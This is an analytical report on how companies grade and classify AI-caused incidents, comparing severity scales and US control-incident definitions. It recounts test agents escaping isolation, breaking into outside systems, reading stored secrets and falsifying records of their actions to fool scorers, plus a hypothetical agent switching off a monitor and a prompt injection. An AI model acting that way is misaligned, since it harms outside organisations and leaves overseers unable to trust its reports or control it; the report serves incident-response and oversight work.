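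The response on July 19 was also much slower than the targets. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, by OpenAI's account, agents got into its store of passwords and keys and read 956 of them. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes each for the notification and the decision, they would have paused the test by 13:03.

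Agents working together can still do a lot in thirty minutes. At their average rate between July 8 and July 13, the agents would have posted roughly 280 messages and files in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

Responders will also need records they can trust. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified records of some of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently to fool the scorer. The cases they noticed were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs, and neither OpenAI nor METR has explained the difference.

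The protocol also depends on employees being willing to raise concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the firings were unrelated to speaking out. The three dispute this and fear the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right, an employee who notices something odd in a test may now hesitate to report it.

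### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It counts these as three incidents, one per organization. In the most serious one, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

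| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the earliest break-in | July 11 | April |
| How the company found out | An alert about activity in its own network | A review of old test records |
| Whether the victim already knew | Yes | No, for the two organizations it had reached by July 30 |
| Tests stopped | July 19, the day of the alert | July 23, the day it first found signs |
| Victims told | July 20, the day it found the link | July 27, three days after it had identified all three incidents |
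| Public announcement | July 21 | July 30 |
| Public severity grade | None | None |

Anthropic's main failure was in detection. Neither it nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had noticed the break-ins, so nobody could escalate them. When reviewers saw the first signs, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, without waiting to confirm what had happened. OpenAI's staff had made the opposite choice on June 27, although they understood the problem better. But Anthropic's reviewers had just read about the Hugging Face intrusion, which made the danger much easier to recognize.

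Anthropic was slower to tell the victims. It identified the incidents on a Friday, when some of the break-ins were already months old, and notified the organizations on Monday.

At first, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models therefore had some reason to think that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. This is a fair defense of some of their behavior, but one older model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

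A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited alignment as well as operational security as a cause. It described two problems: models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm for a narrow task. Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave more weight to misalignment as it learned more.

Anthropic also found a weakness in its training process similar to OpenAI's on June 27. Automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed some of the flags as false positives. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

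Its new safeguard for internal tests is a program that detects when a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The program blocks the action and ends the task before it alerts a person. This is safer than OpenAI's 30 minutes if the program recognizes the behavior, and a false alarm ends only one test run. The same rule would be harder to use for an agent repairing a live service, because ending its task halfway could prolong an outage.

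## Whether an AI cause should change the grade

Meta gave its second-highest grade to a data exposure that began with an AI agent's bad advice, and grading by harm suited that case. OpenAI let a hacking test continue after its staff found agents using a server as a message board. Its responders had almost no harm to grade at that point, but two weeks later the same agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether the AI's role should have affected the grading depends partly on what it means for an AI system to cause an incident.

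### When AI counts as a cause

Lawyers often start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause, which is called the but-for test. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act, uses a version of this test. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Article 73 has no practical effect yet, but a company can use the test in its own reviews.

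Suppose the payroll company's coding agent removed the permission check while trying to speed up the payslip page. Without that change, nobody would have seen a stranger's payslip, so the agent was a cause. An engineer might have made the same mistake, as Meta and Amazon argued about their own incidents, but that doesn't show the AI played no part, just as a driver who hits a cyclist has still caused the crash even if other drivers are equally careless.

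Under this test, an incident usually has several causes. Meta's exposure depended on the agent's wrong advice, the employee's decision to follow it, and permissions that let one employee expose so much. Reviewers should therefore ask whether AI was one of the causes, because asking for a single cause encourages people to pick the one that suits them.

The but-for test can also find too many causes or too few. If an AI assistant scheduled the meeting at which engineers decided on a bad change, the change might not have happened without the assistant, but the assistant did nothing wrong. The Commission avoids this problem by asking about a malfunction or incident, not the mere presence of AI. The test can miss a cause if a faulty script would have removed the same permission check a minute after the agent did. The payslips would have leaked either way, so the agent doesn't count as a cause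 under a simple but-for test. The words "in its concrete form" help because the leak that actually happened started earlier and came from the agent.

An AI can still be a cause of an incident when a person acts on its advice. The Commission accepts indirect causation, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis from an AI system. By the same reasoning, AI was a cause of the incident at Meta, and of the one at Amazon in which an engineer followed advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. The AI would not have been a cause if the engineer had already decided to make the same change. If the advice was right and the engineer misread it, the AI's output contributed but the AI did not malfunction, so the review should record the misreading as the fault.

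An AI cause is harder to see when an agent works through an engineer's account, because the access log shows the engineer making a permitted change. Responders may then log the incident as user error before anyone asks whether the engineer or the agent chose the change. Giving each agent its own account would show which of them acted, but not why.

The hardest part of investigating an AI incident is often finding out why the agent acted as it did. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Turri (2026) notes that observers struggle to work out a system's underlying behavior from what they can see. The failure may also depend on the setting, or on a data update or retraining that happened long before the incident.

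Reviewers can partly work out why the agent gave the wrong advice by running it again. If it gives the wrong advice in 90 of 100 runs when it can read the old wiki page, and in 3 of 100 when it can't, the page was very probably a cause. This works only if the company has kept the agent's instructions, permissions and context. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) warns that current memory systems for agents may not support such an investigation.

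In the first hour, responders rarely have time to establish whether AI caused the incident. One method of labeling causes in the AI Incident Database marks each as "known" or "potential". A company could do the same, recording AI as a potential cause during the incident and leaving confirmation to the post-incident review.

### The US definition of a control incident

An agent that an attacker has misled passes the but-for test, because the harm needed the agent's action. US agencies nevertheless exclude most such cases from the category that they created in October 2026 for agents acting on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by four conditions:

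- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed those measures to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

An event can count as a control incident without causing harm, and it can happen in development, testing or use. The agencies do not define "significant", so each company has to decide which breaches are too small to count.

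The agencies call the second condition "uninstructed", and they apply it to the action rather than the whole task. The payroll company told its agent to speed up a page, but nobody told it to remove the permission check. If an engineer had told it to, the action would have been instructed, even if the order was unwise. Similarly, OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only the targets in the test.

If a prompt injection hidden in a support ticket makes the agent email the payslip file to an outside address, the agencies treat the action as instructed because an adversary directed it, even though the payroll company would never have wanted it. They take the same view of a model that someone deliberately built with a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for bad behavior.

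This exclusion makes sense when responding to an incident but is less helpful for counting failures. An agent that follows instructions in any text it reads has a serious weakness, and a company that records only control incidents would miss it.

The agencies say only that an injected prompt can't be the *primary* cause of a control incident, which allows for mixed cases. If the agent emailed the payslips as the attacker asked and then deleted its own activity logs without being told to, the deletion could still qualify as a control incident.

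Agents can also direct each other, as they did on OpenAI's message board. Those messages probably don't count as instructions, since they came from neither the operator nor an adversary, and the definition covers groups of agents. The definition is less clear about cases where one company's agent persuades another company's agent to break a rule.

The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, evading a monitor without causing harm might not count, while an action that an attacker induced might. A company should use the definition in the guidance instead.

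The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| During a hacking test, an agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent runs a factory conveyor belt much faster than its operator allows | Yes | Probably not |
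| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden text and emails out payslips | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours | No | No |

The two categories probably overlap more than the agencies suggest. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of security policy, so an agent that switches off a monitor has probably caused one even if no data was at risk. The security team can therefore open an incident under its existing rules, but it has no reason to grade that incident above the bottom level.

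The control incident also fills a gap in NIST's earlier categories. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed a working definition of AI-induced incidents that required harm, and their other category covered attacks on AI. Neither category included an agent that evaded a safeguard without harming anyone and without an attacker's involvement.

### Three definitions of an AI incident

Definitions written for databases and laws differ mainly on whether harm has to occur and how bad it has to be.

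| Source | Does a near miss count? | Harm required | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, which may be only alleged | An AI system is "implicated" |
| OECD | No | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of human, labor or intellectual property rights | AI's development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
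| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | No | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | An incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |

Suppose the payroll company's agent removes the permission check at 2:10, and an engineer notices and restores it at 2:12. According to the logs, nobody opened the page in between. This could count as a near harm in the AI Incident Database. It is not an incident under the OECD's definition or a serious incident under the EU's, because no harm resulted. It is probably a control incident, if removing a security check counts as significant. On PagerDuty's scale it could be a SEV-1, because the flaw exposed customer data even though nobody viewed it.

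If one customer had opened a stranger's payslip during those two minutes, the OECD's definition might well cover the event as a breach of privacy rights. It is arguable whether the EU's definition would cover it.

Experts can disagree even about a single definition, as they did after OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a compliance training firm, argues that the AI Act may not have required the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

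Sidhu and colleagues also point out that there is no settled way to count a failure that repeats. If the same fault in an agent exposes a few payslips at each of 40 customers, the payroll company could log 40 minor incidents or one major one. A grade based on the harm in each incident will then depend on how the company groups the failures.

### Grading by harm and recording the cause separately

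Many companies already grade incidents by harm alone, if only by default. Severity on PagerDuty's and Atlassian's scales doesn't depend on whether a person, a script or an AI agent caused the incident.

This approach is fast, because responders can usually see that data is exposed long before they know why. It also keeps records comparable. If a company adds a level for AI in 2026, its managers can't tell from the number of SEV-1s whether 2026 was worse than 2025. The approach also avoids giving people a reason to hide AI's role. Amazon called an incident "unrelated to AI" after an engineer followed an AI tool's advice, and it would have had a stronger motive to do so if admitting AI's role had raised the grade.

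The cause then goes in its own field. Classification schemes for AI incidents already separate cause from harm. MIT's AI Risk Repository, for example, has one scheme for causes and another for types of harm. The first records the entity responsible, whether it acted intentionally and when. Sidhu and colleagues consider several such schemes useful because people use them to answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions create conflicting duties.

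A separate field for the cause helps only if someone fills it in and reads it. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, and none of them covers the whole database. GitLab guarantees retrospectives only for its worst incidents, and under a policy like that, the cause of a minor incident might get little attention. A company that grades by harm alone should let the cause field trigger a review whatever the grade.

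### Raising the grade for an AI cause

The argument for a higher grade is that an AI could repeat the same fault many times. An engineer who removes a permission check by mistake will probably be careful for a while, but an agent may make the same change again the next day. Every other copy of the model may make it too, faster than people can check the results.

The size of this risk depends on four numbers:

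further incidents = tasks per day × chance of the fault in each task × days until the fix × share of faults that reviewers miss

Suppose the company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a day, one task in 2,000 contains the fault, the fix takes three days, and reviewers miss one fault in ten. The company can expect 20,000 × 1/2,000 × 3 × 1/10 = 3 more incidents before the fix is finished.

Testing may not reveal the danger, either. If reviewers ran the agent 300 times on similar tasks, they would have about an 86% chance of seeing no fault. They would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A clean retest after an AI error is therefore weak evidence that the error won't return. That is a fair reason to treat the incident as unfinished.

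These are good reasons to raise a grade when a fault can spread, whether or not AI caused it. A faulty deployment script can damage every server it reaches, and a flaw in a widely used program exists in every copy. However, an AI agent that failed because of one oddly worded ticket may never do so again. Google Cloud already considers whether an incident is isolated, continuing or contained, and this test applies to both faulty scripts and faulty agents.

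An automatic increase would also lose its meaning as companies use more AI. If AI tools wrote most of a company's code, AI would be a cause of most of its software faults, and most of its software incidents would be graded one level higher. Incidents once graded SEV-3 would become SEV-2s and wake more people, but the higher grade wouldn't help anyone tell which of them mattered.

This may be why the position has few visible supporters. None of the company scales described above adds a level for an AI cause, and the agencies' guidance does not recommend one.

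### A second scale for loss of control

The remaining option is to keep the harm scale unchanged and add a second scale that measures how far an AI system escaped its operator's control. NIST, NSA and CISA come close to recommending this, since they advise companies to set severity scores for control incidents and near misses. OpenAI's planned levels for signs of misalignment would do something similar.

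Researchers disagree about what such a scale would measure. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), some treat losing control of an AI as a psychological harm in itself, but the more common view treats it as a hazard, a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the second view. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

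The hazard view makes the better case for a second scale, because a hazard can vary independently of the harm done so far. An agent can wreck a database while staying within its instructions, or break every rule it has without damaging anything, so a single number can't represent both hazard and harm. If loss of control were simply another harm, a company could add it to its existing list beside outages and leaks.

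The two grades also call for different people. When data is exposed, engineers need to secure it. When an agent has worked around its limits, someone has to decide whether to pause other copies of it, and people who understand the model's training need to examine what it did. In July, OpenAI's responders repaired a compromised server without those people, and the agents were back on the internet within two days.

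A second scale has drawbacks. An engineer responding to an incident at two in the morning would have one more decision to make, and companies would have to agree on what they are grading. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control in AI, defense, aviation and nuclear power and did not find one that policymakers could readily apply.

The second scale can also end up measuring harm. The agencies suggest that the severity of a control incident may depend on both what the agent did and how much it affected systems. In the *Playbook*, the mild level called "deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience. Under either approach, an evasion that harmed nothing could get a low score or none, which would defeat the purpose of the second scale. A company that already has a harm scale should leave harm out of the second one.

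Intent is harder still to grade. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. An agent's written reasoning may show that it knew it was breaking a rule, as it did for many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the reasoning may be missing or misleading, and a responder can't wait for researchers to determine whether the AI acted intentionally. The agencies' definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent did and what it had been told to do, though evidence of intent could raise the grade later.

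### Two test cases

Two invented incidents at the payroll company show how the three approaches differ.

In the first case, a chatbot tells three customers that the help line opens at 8:00, when it opens at 9:00. They call early and get no answer. The error is entirely the AI's, and the harm is trivial.

In the second, a monitor blocks a coding agent from using a folder. The agent writes that it is not allowed to change the monitor, switches it off anyway, finishes its task and switches it back on. The folder holds only old test files, so nobody is harmed.

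| Approach | Wrong opening hours | Monitor switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Harm alone, with the cause recorded | SEV-5, with AI as the cause | SEV-5, with AI as the cause |
| One level higher for an AI cause | SEV-4 | SEV-4 |
| Separate harm and control scales | SEV-5 for harm, no control grade | SEV-5 for harm, high control grade |

Grading by harm alone gives the chatbot case the right grade. But it also gives the monitor case a SEV-5, and an engineer who sees that grade will file a ticket instead of responding immediately. The cause field doesn't distinguish the two cases either, unless it records what the agent did as well as that AI was involved.

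Adding a level for an AI cause rates the chatbot incident as too severe and the monitor incident as not severe enough. A supporter could reply that the increase should apply only to faults likely to spread. That would help with the monitor incident if the company runs many copies of the agent, but it would also raise the chatbot incident's grade, because the chatbot may repeat the wrong hours to everyone who asks.

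Only the separate scales distinguish the two cases. They would also have helped with the real incidents. Meta's exposure would have kept its Sev 1 for harm and received a modest grade for control, because the agent posted an answer without approval but changed nothing else. OpenAI's June 27 alert would have received a low grade for harm and a high one for control, because the agents had bypassed their isolation.

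The company still needs one rule for whom to page, and it could use the worse of the two grades. Averaging them would lower the grade of an incident in which the company lost control of an agent but no harm resulted. The company should also give whoever is paged for a high control grade the authority to pause every copy of the agent. A higher grade on June 27 would have made little difference at OpenAI if it had only led another person to agree that the test could continue.

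## Severity scales written for AI-caused incidents

US agencies advise companies to score how badly an AI agent got out of control but have not published a scale for it. Researchers proposed several scales in 2026, for purposes ranging from alerting foreign governments to sorting the output of monitoring software. A company would have to adapt any of these scales before an on-call engineer could use it.

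### What the US agencies ask for

Practice 2.1 in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is to establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for control incidents and near misses. An indicator might be an agent writing to a server that its task doesn't require. The criteria would determine whether that counts as a control incident, and the score would rate its severity. The agencies list this practice under preparation, so companies should do it before an incident.

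The agencies don't define a severity scale, but list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Until they define one, two companies can both follow practice 2.1 and give the same escape very different scores.

It is unclear whether NIST's other work will fill this gap. NIST's summary of IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, does not mention severity grades. The future work it lists includes monitoring, evidence collection, and resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon described plans to update the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. These recommendations would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so a scale based on them might give a low grade to an incident in which an agent switched off a monitor but harmed nobody.

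OpenAI has not published its planned severity levels for signs of misalignment either.

### The April 2026 escalation framework

The most detailed proposal, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), sets criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs attention from more than one country. It gives each incident one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action is necessary. The paper also offers its criteria to AI developers who are designing internal escalation rules.

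They considered 27 factors and settled on eight criteria, which an assessor goes through in order:

| Criterion | Question | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal role | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Discard if not |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | Discard if so |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Is it one of a few events that always need an international response? | Escalate if so |
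| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Assess them together if so |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it? | Escalate if it is above the threshold |
| 6. Spread | Could it cross borders, and can anyone contain it? | Can justify action even if the harm so far is low |
| 7. Irreversibility | Could it leave harm that nobody can undo? | The same |
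| 8. Near miss | Did it come close to serious harm, and were the controls adequate? | The same |

The immediate triggers are for events that may lead to a catastrophe before anyone can confirm harm. Gomez and colleagues give three examples:

- an AI system provides expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone steals the weights of a model that would be significantly useful for misuse without its safeguards
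- an AI system evades the control of the company that developed it

A developer can tell that its model's weights have been stolen but not what the thief does with them. Under California's SB 53, it might not have to report the theft until someone has died or been injured as a result.

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the eight criteria because responders can rarely determine it early on and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. The International Health Regulations, under which countries report disease outbreaks, likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

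Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten reported incidents:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualized images of people without their consent, including minors, with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
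| Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles and media made with AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, and AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
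| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

A serious incident can still be classed as "discard". The school shooting fails the first criterion because AI could have been used to detect the danger but did not cause it. A company that adopted these outcomes would need to rename this one, since an engineer could easily take "discard" as permission to close the ticket.

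### Five levels of harm

The fifth criterion needs a harm scale. Gomez and colleagues use levels up to 5, and they treat a level 4 incident as reason to escalate in any sector. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from MIT, gives thresholds for a similar scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
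| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilizational |

Higher numbers are worse, the reverse of SEV levels. A company that used both scales would need different names for them, because a "level 1" incident would be trivial while a "SEV-1" would be an emergency.

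The scale was written for experts judging what AI might do between 2025 and 2030, so it has to cover outcomes as severe as extinction. This leaves little room to distinguish between ordinary incidents. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used a related set of ratings for incidents involving self-driving vehicles and reports that 96% were "negligible" or "minor" and only three were "substantial". If a company's AI incidents were distributed similarly, the rating would rarely help an engineer decide which of two incidents to handle first.

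The scale also puts very different harms at the same level. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders in the March incident that its AI tool Q contributed to. If the average order was worth $40, the lost sales came to about $4.8 million, which is level 3, the same level as up to 99 deaths. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any such scale involves value judgments, and that harms that are easy to count tend to get more attention than diffuse ones.

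Thompson's slides round ambiguous cases down, while PagerDuty tells responders to round them up. Rounding down may suit a survey, where an inflated answer can distort the results, but in a live incident it would encourage responders to wait for proof of harm.

### Classes for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* grades incidents by how much disruption to critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks, they would justify:

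- Class 0 does not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure. The measures affect a single data center at most.
- Class 1 justifies significant restrictions.
- Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown.

The paper's classes cover only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI shut down its own agents in July without outside help, so the Hugging Face intrusion would be Class 0 at most and probably falls below the scale. The same is probably true of nearly everything else a company's responders are likely to see.

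The classes are also somewhat circular as a way of grading incidents. They indicate how drastic the response should be, but a responder has to judge that before choosing a class. The paper describes the boundaries between classes as grey. The classes may be most useful to a company as a reminder that it would lack the authority to handle some incidents. It could decide in advance whom in government to call if shutting down its own machines would no longer stop a model.

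### A military scale for monitoring AI agents

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E has four severity levels for safety risks in complex systems. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted them to grade failures in the work of AI agents:

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1. Catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Escalate immediately and stop automated work |
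| L2. Critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the results before anyone relies on them |
| L3. Marginal | Makes results worse but still usable | Check a sample periodically |
| L4. Negligible | Has little effect | Handle automatically or later |

These levels are closer to what an engineer needs because each includes an instruction. They rate how the agent's work failed rather than how much harm followed, so a dangerous error can be an L2 even if someone catches it in time.

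Boston and colleagues tested the approach on an AI system for auditing company accounts. They invented financial documents for 120 companies and ran the system 220 times. In 100 of the runs, the documents contained one deliberate error, such as an invoice total that didn't add up. The system itself had two known faults. It treated every document as an invoice, and it compared documents without being given anything to compare them with.

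The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The method sent the 243 rated L2, about 2% of the total, to people and left the 10,210 rated L3 to automatic tracking.

The severity of each finding depended on which monitor produced it, because the researchers had assigned each monitor a level in advance. The test therefore shows that the software followed its routing rules, but not that it could tell a serious failure from a minor one. Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 arose because the test setup mistakenly counted hidden Mac files as documents, leaving 23 others. No finding was an L1 or L4, so the rule for stopping automated work was never used.

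The monitors also couldn't distinguish the runs with deliberate errors from the clean ones, because the system's own faults hid the difference. Boston and colleagues conclude that companies should start monitoring early and fix such faults first. Their advice is sensible, and it implies that a severity scale can't compensate for monitors that miss the problem.

### Grading near misses by what could have happened

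Company severity scales mostly measure harm that has happened or is about to happen. PagerDuty's SEV-1 for exposed customer data is a partial exception, since it applies even if nobody looked at the data. Aviation, industrial safety and banking have established ways to handle near misses, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them.

"Near miss" has two meanings here. NIST, NSA and CISA use it for an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, such as when an agent tries to switch off a monitor and a permission setting stops it. If the agent succeeds, the agencies call it a control incident, even if nobody is harmed. On a harm scale, both would be near misses. The activity OpenAI's staff saw on June 27 was already a control incident under the agencies' definition, because the agents had got around their isolation.

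To grade a near miss by potential harm, a company can ask what the same fault would have done on an ordinary day. In the payroll company's near miss, an engineer restored the permission check two minutes after an agent removed it. If the page gets 30 visits an hour at that time of night, the company could expect one visit in two minutes, and the chance of none is about 37%. At 9:00 on Monday, with 1,800 visits an hour, it could expect 60 visits in the same two minutes. If engineers usually take half an hour to notice such a fault, it could expect 900. The near miss deserves a grade based on the 900 visits, because only the late hour and the engineer's quick fix kept the actual number at zero.

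A near miss is less worrying if a control prevented the harm. If a reviewer had rejected the agent's change before it went live, the potential harm would have been the same, but the company would know that at least one safeguard worked. Gomez and colleagues consider the adequacy of controls in their last criterion for a similar reason.

Their example of a strong near miss is Moltbook. Security researchers accessed its exposed database in under three minutes and got about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in as a user. A criminal could have done the same. The outcome was an alert, which seems right for an exposure that researchers happened to find.

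Grading by potential harm can overstate severity, because almost any fault could lead to disaster through a long enough chain of events. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours could, in theory, keep someone from reaching a pharmacy. Google's advice to use the highest likely risk, not the worst conceivable one, also works for near misses.

### Grouping small incidents that share a cause

Grading each incident separately can miss a serious problem made up of many small ones. Grok's users made sexualized images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and a company that graded each image separately might never have declared a major incident.

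Under the fourth criterion, assessors look for incidents below the threshold that share a cause and occurred within a set period, and then grade their combined harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of shared cause:

- technical, such as the same model, dataset or infrastructure
- capability, when different models start to behave in similar ways
- contextual, such as similar uses of different systems, or the same attacker

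The US national scoring system already takes account of connected incidents, but applying this kind of grouping to faults in AI systems is new. Those faults may be connected by a behavior that a model learned in training.

The rule could have helped OpenAI. If the company had logged the late-May sighting, the June 27 alert and the July 5 server compromise with the same suspected cause, the leaders of the July response could have seen a pattern several days before the break-in. A 30-day window would have left out the May sighting, though, because the events span roughly 40 days.

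How broadly a company defines a cause matters just as much. In March, staff at Meta and Amazon followed wrong advice from internal AI tools, and the two incidents could count as a contextual group. But if "an AI model gave a wrong answer" is enough to connect two incidents, nearly every AI incident belongs to one group that never closes. A useful cause is one a team could fix, such as a tool that presents old wiki pages as current.

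Some patterns are visible only when incidents from several companies are compared, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during hacking tests. Gomez and colleagues say companies would need to share data and use the same definitions to find such patterns. Even that would not catch everything, since it was intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors who uncovered the Russian influence campaigns.

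Other problems, like signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users, have no starting event. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring a normal rate and treating a clear rise as an incident. A company could do this for its agents' attempts to get around a block. Suppose it normally sees two attempts a week and then sees eight. If the attempts are independent and the normal rate hasn't changed, eight or more would occur by chance in about one week out of 900. Someone should therefore investigate, even if every attempt failed.

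### The Meta and OpenAI cases on two scales

PagerDuty's scale and the April 2026 criteria rank the Meta and OpenAI cases in opposite order. This comparison uses Thompson's harm thresholds, which may differ from those of Gomez and colleagues.

| Case | PagerDuty's scale | April 2026 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's data exposure in March | SEV-1 | Probably discard |
| OpenAI's alert of June 27 | SEV-2 if a responder thinks it needs an incident response, and otherwise much lower | At least alert |
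| The Hugging Face intrusion, as OpenAI understood it on July 20 | SEV-2 for the same reason | Escalate |

Meta's case would be a SEV-1 on PagerDuty's scale because it exposed users' data. Under the April criteria, it is in scope and passes the causal test, since the agent's wrong advice led to the exposure. It doesn't meet any of the immediate triggers. The harm looks like level 1 or 2, because the exposure lasted about two hours and there is no evidence of misuse. Meta's users live in many countries, but the company contained the problem itself, so other governments had little to do. An assessor could cite Moltbook to argue for an alert, but outsiders could get into Moltbook's database, while only Meta's own engineers could see the data it exposed.

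This outcome depends on how many users' data the engineers could see, which Meta has not published. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a similar five-level scale on which a privacy breach affecting more than a million people is level 4. If the engineers could see the data of that many users, and if those users count as affected, the incident would go from discard to escalate. It would also be at the same level as an event that killed hundreds of thousands of people, which suggests that the privacy threshold is far too low for a company with billions of users.

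OpenAI's June 27 alert meets none of PagerDuty's explicit conditions for the top levels. It could be a SEV-2 only if an employee thought it needed an incident response. The responders who let the test continue evidently didn't, so their rating on this scale would only have reflected the judgment they had already made.

The April criteria would have given them a stronger reason to act. The agents had got around their isolation, which arguably meets the trigger for an AI system that has evaded its developer's control, although one could object that OpenAI could still stop the test at any time. On the remaining criteria, the assessor would find a link with the May sighting, very little harm so far, and a failed control. Those findings support at least an alert, the same outcome as for the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer.

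By July 20, the agents had broken into another company and OpenAI had taken more than a week to find out. It is hard to argue that OpenAI still controlled the agents during the break-in, so the outcome is to escalate, however little harm they did.

The results differ because the two systems are meant for different decisions. PagerDuty's scale is for deciding how urgently a company should help its own customers, and Meta's users needed their data closed off at once. The April criteria from Gomez and colleagues are for judging whether a problem could grow beyond the people already handling it, as OpenAI's could. A company using only the April criteria might leave a data leak until morning, and one using only PagerDuty's scale could let a test like OpenAI's continue.

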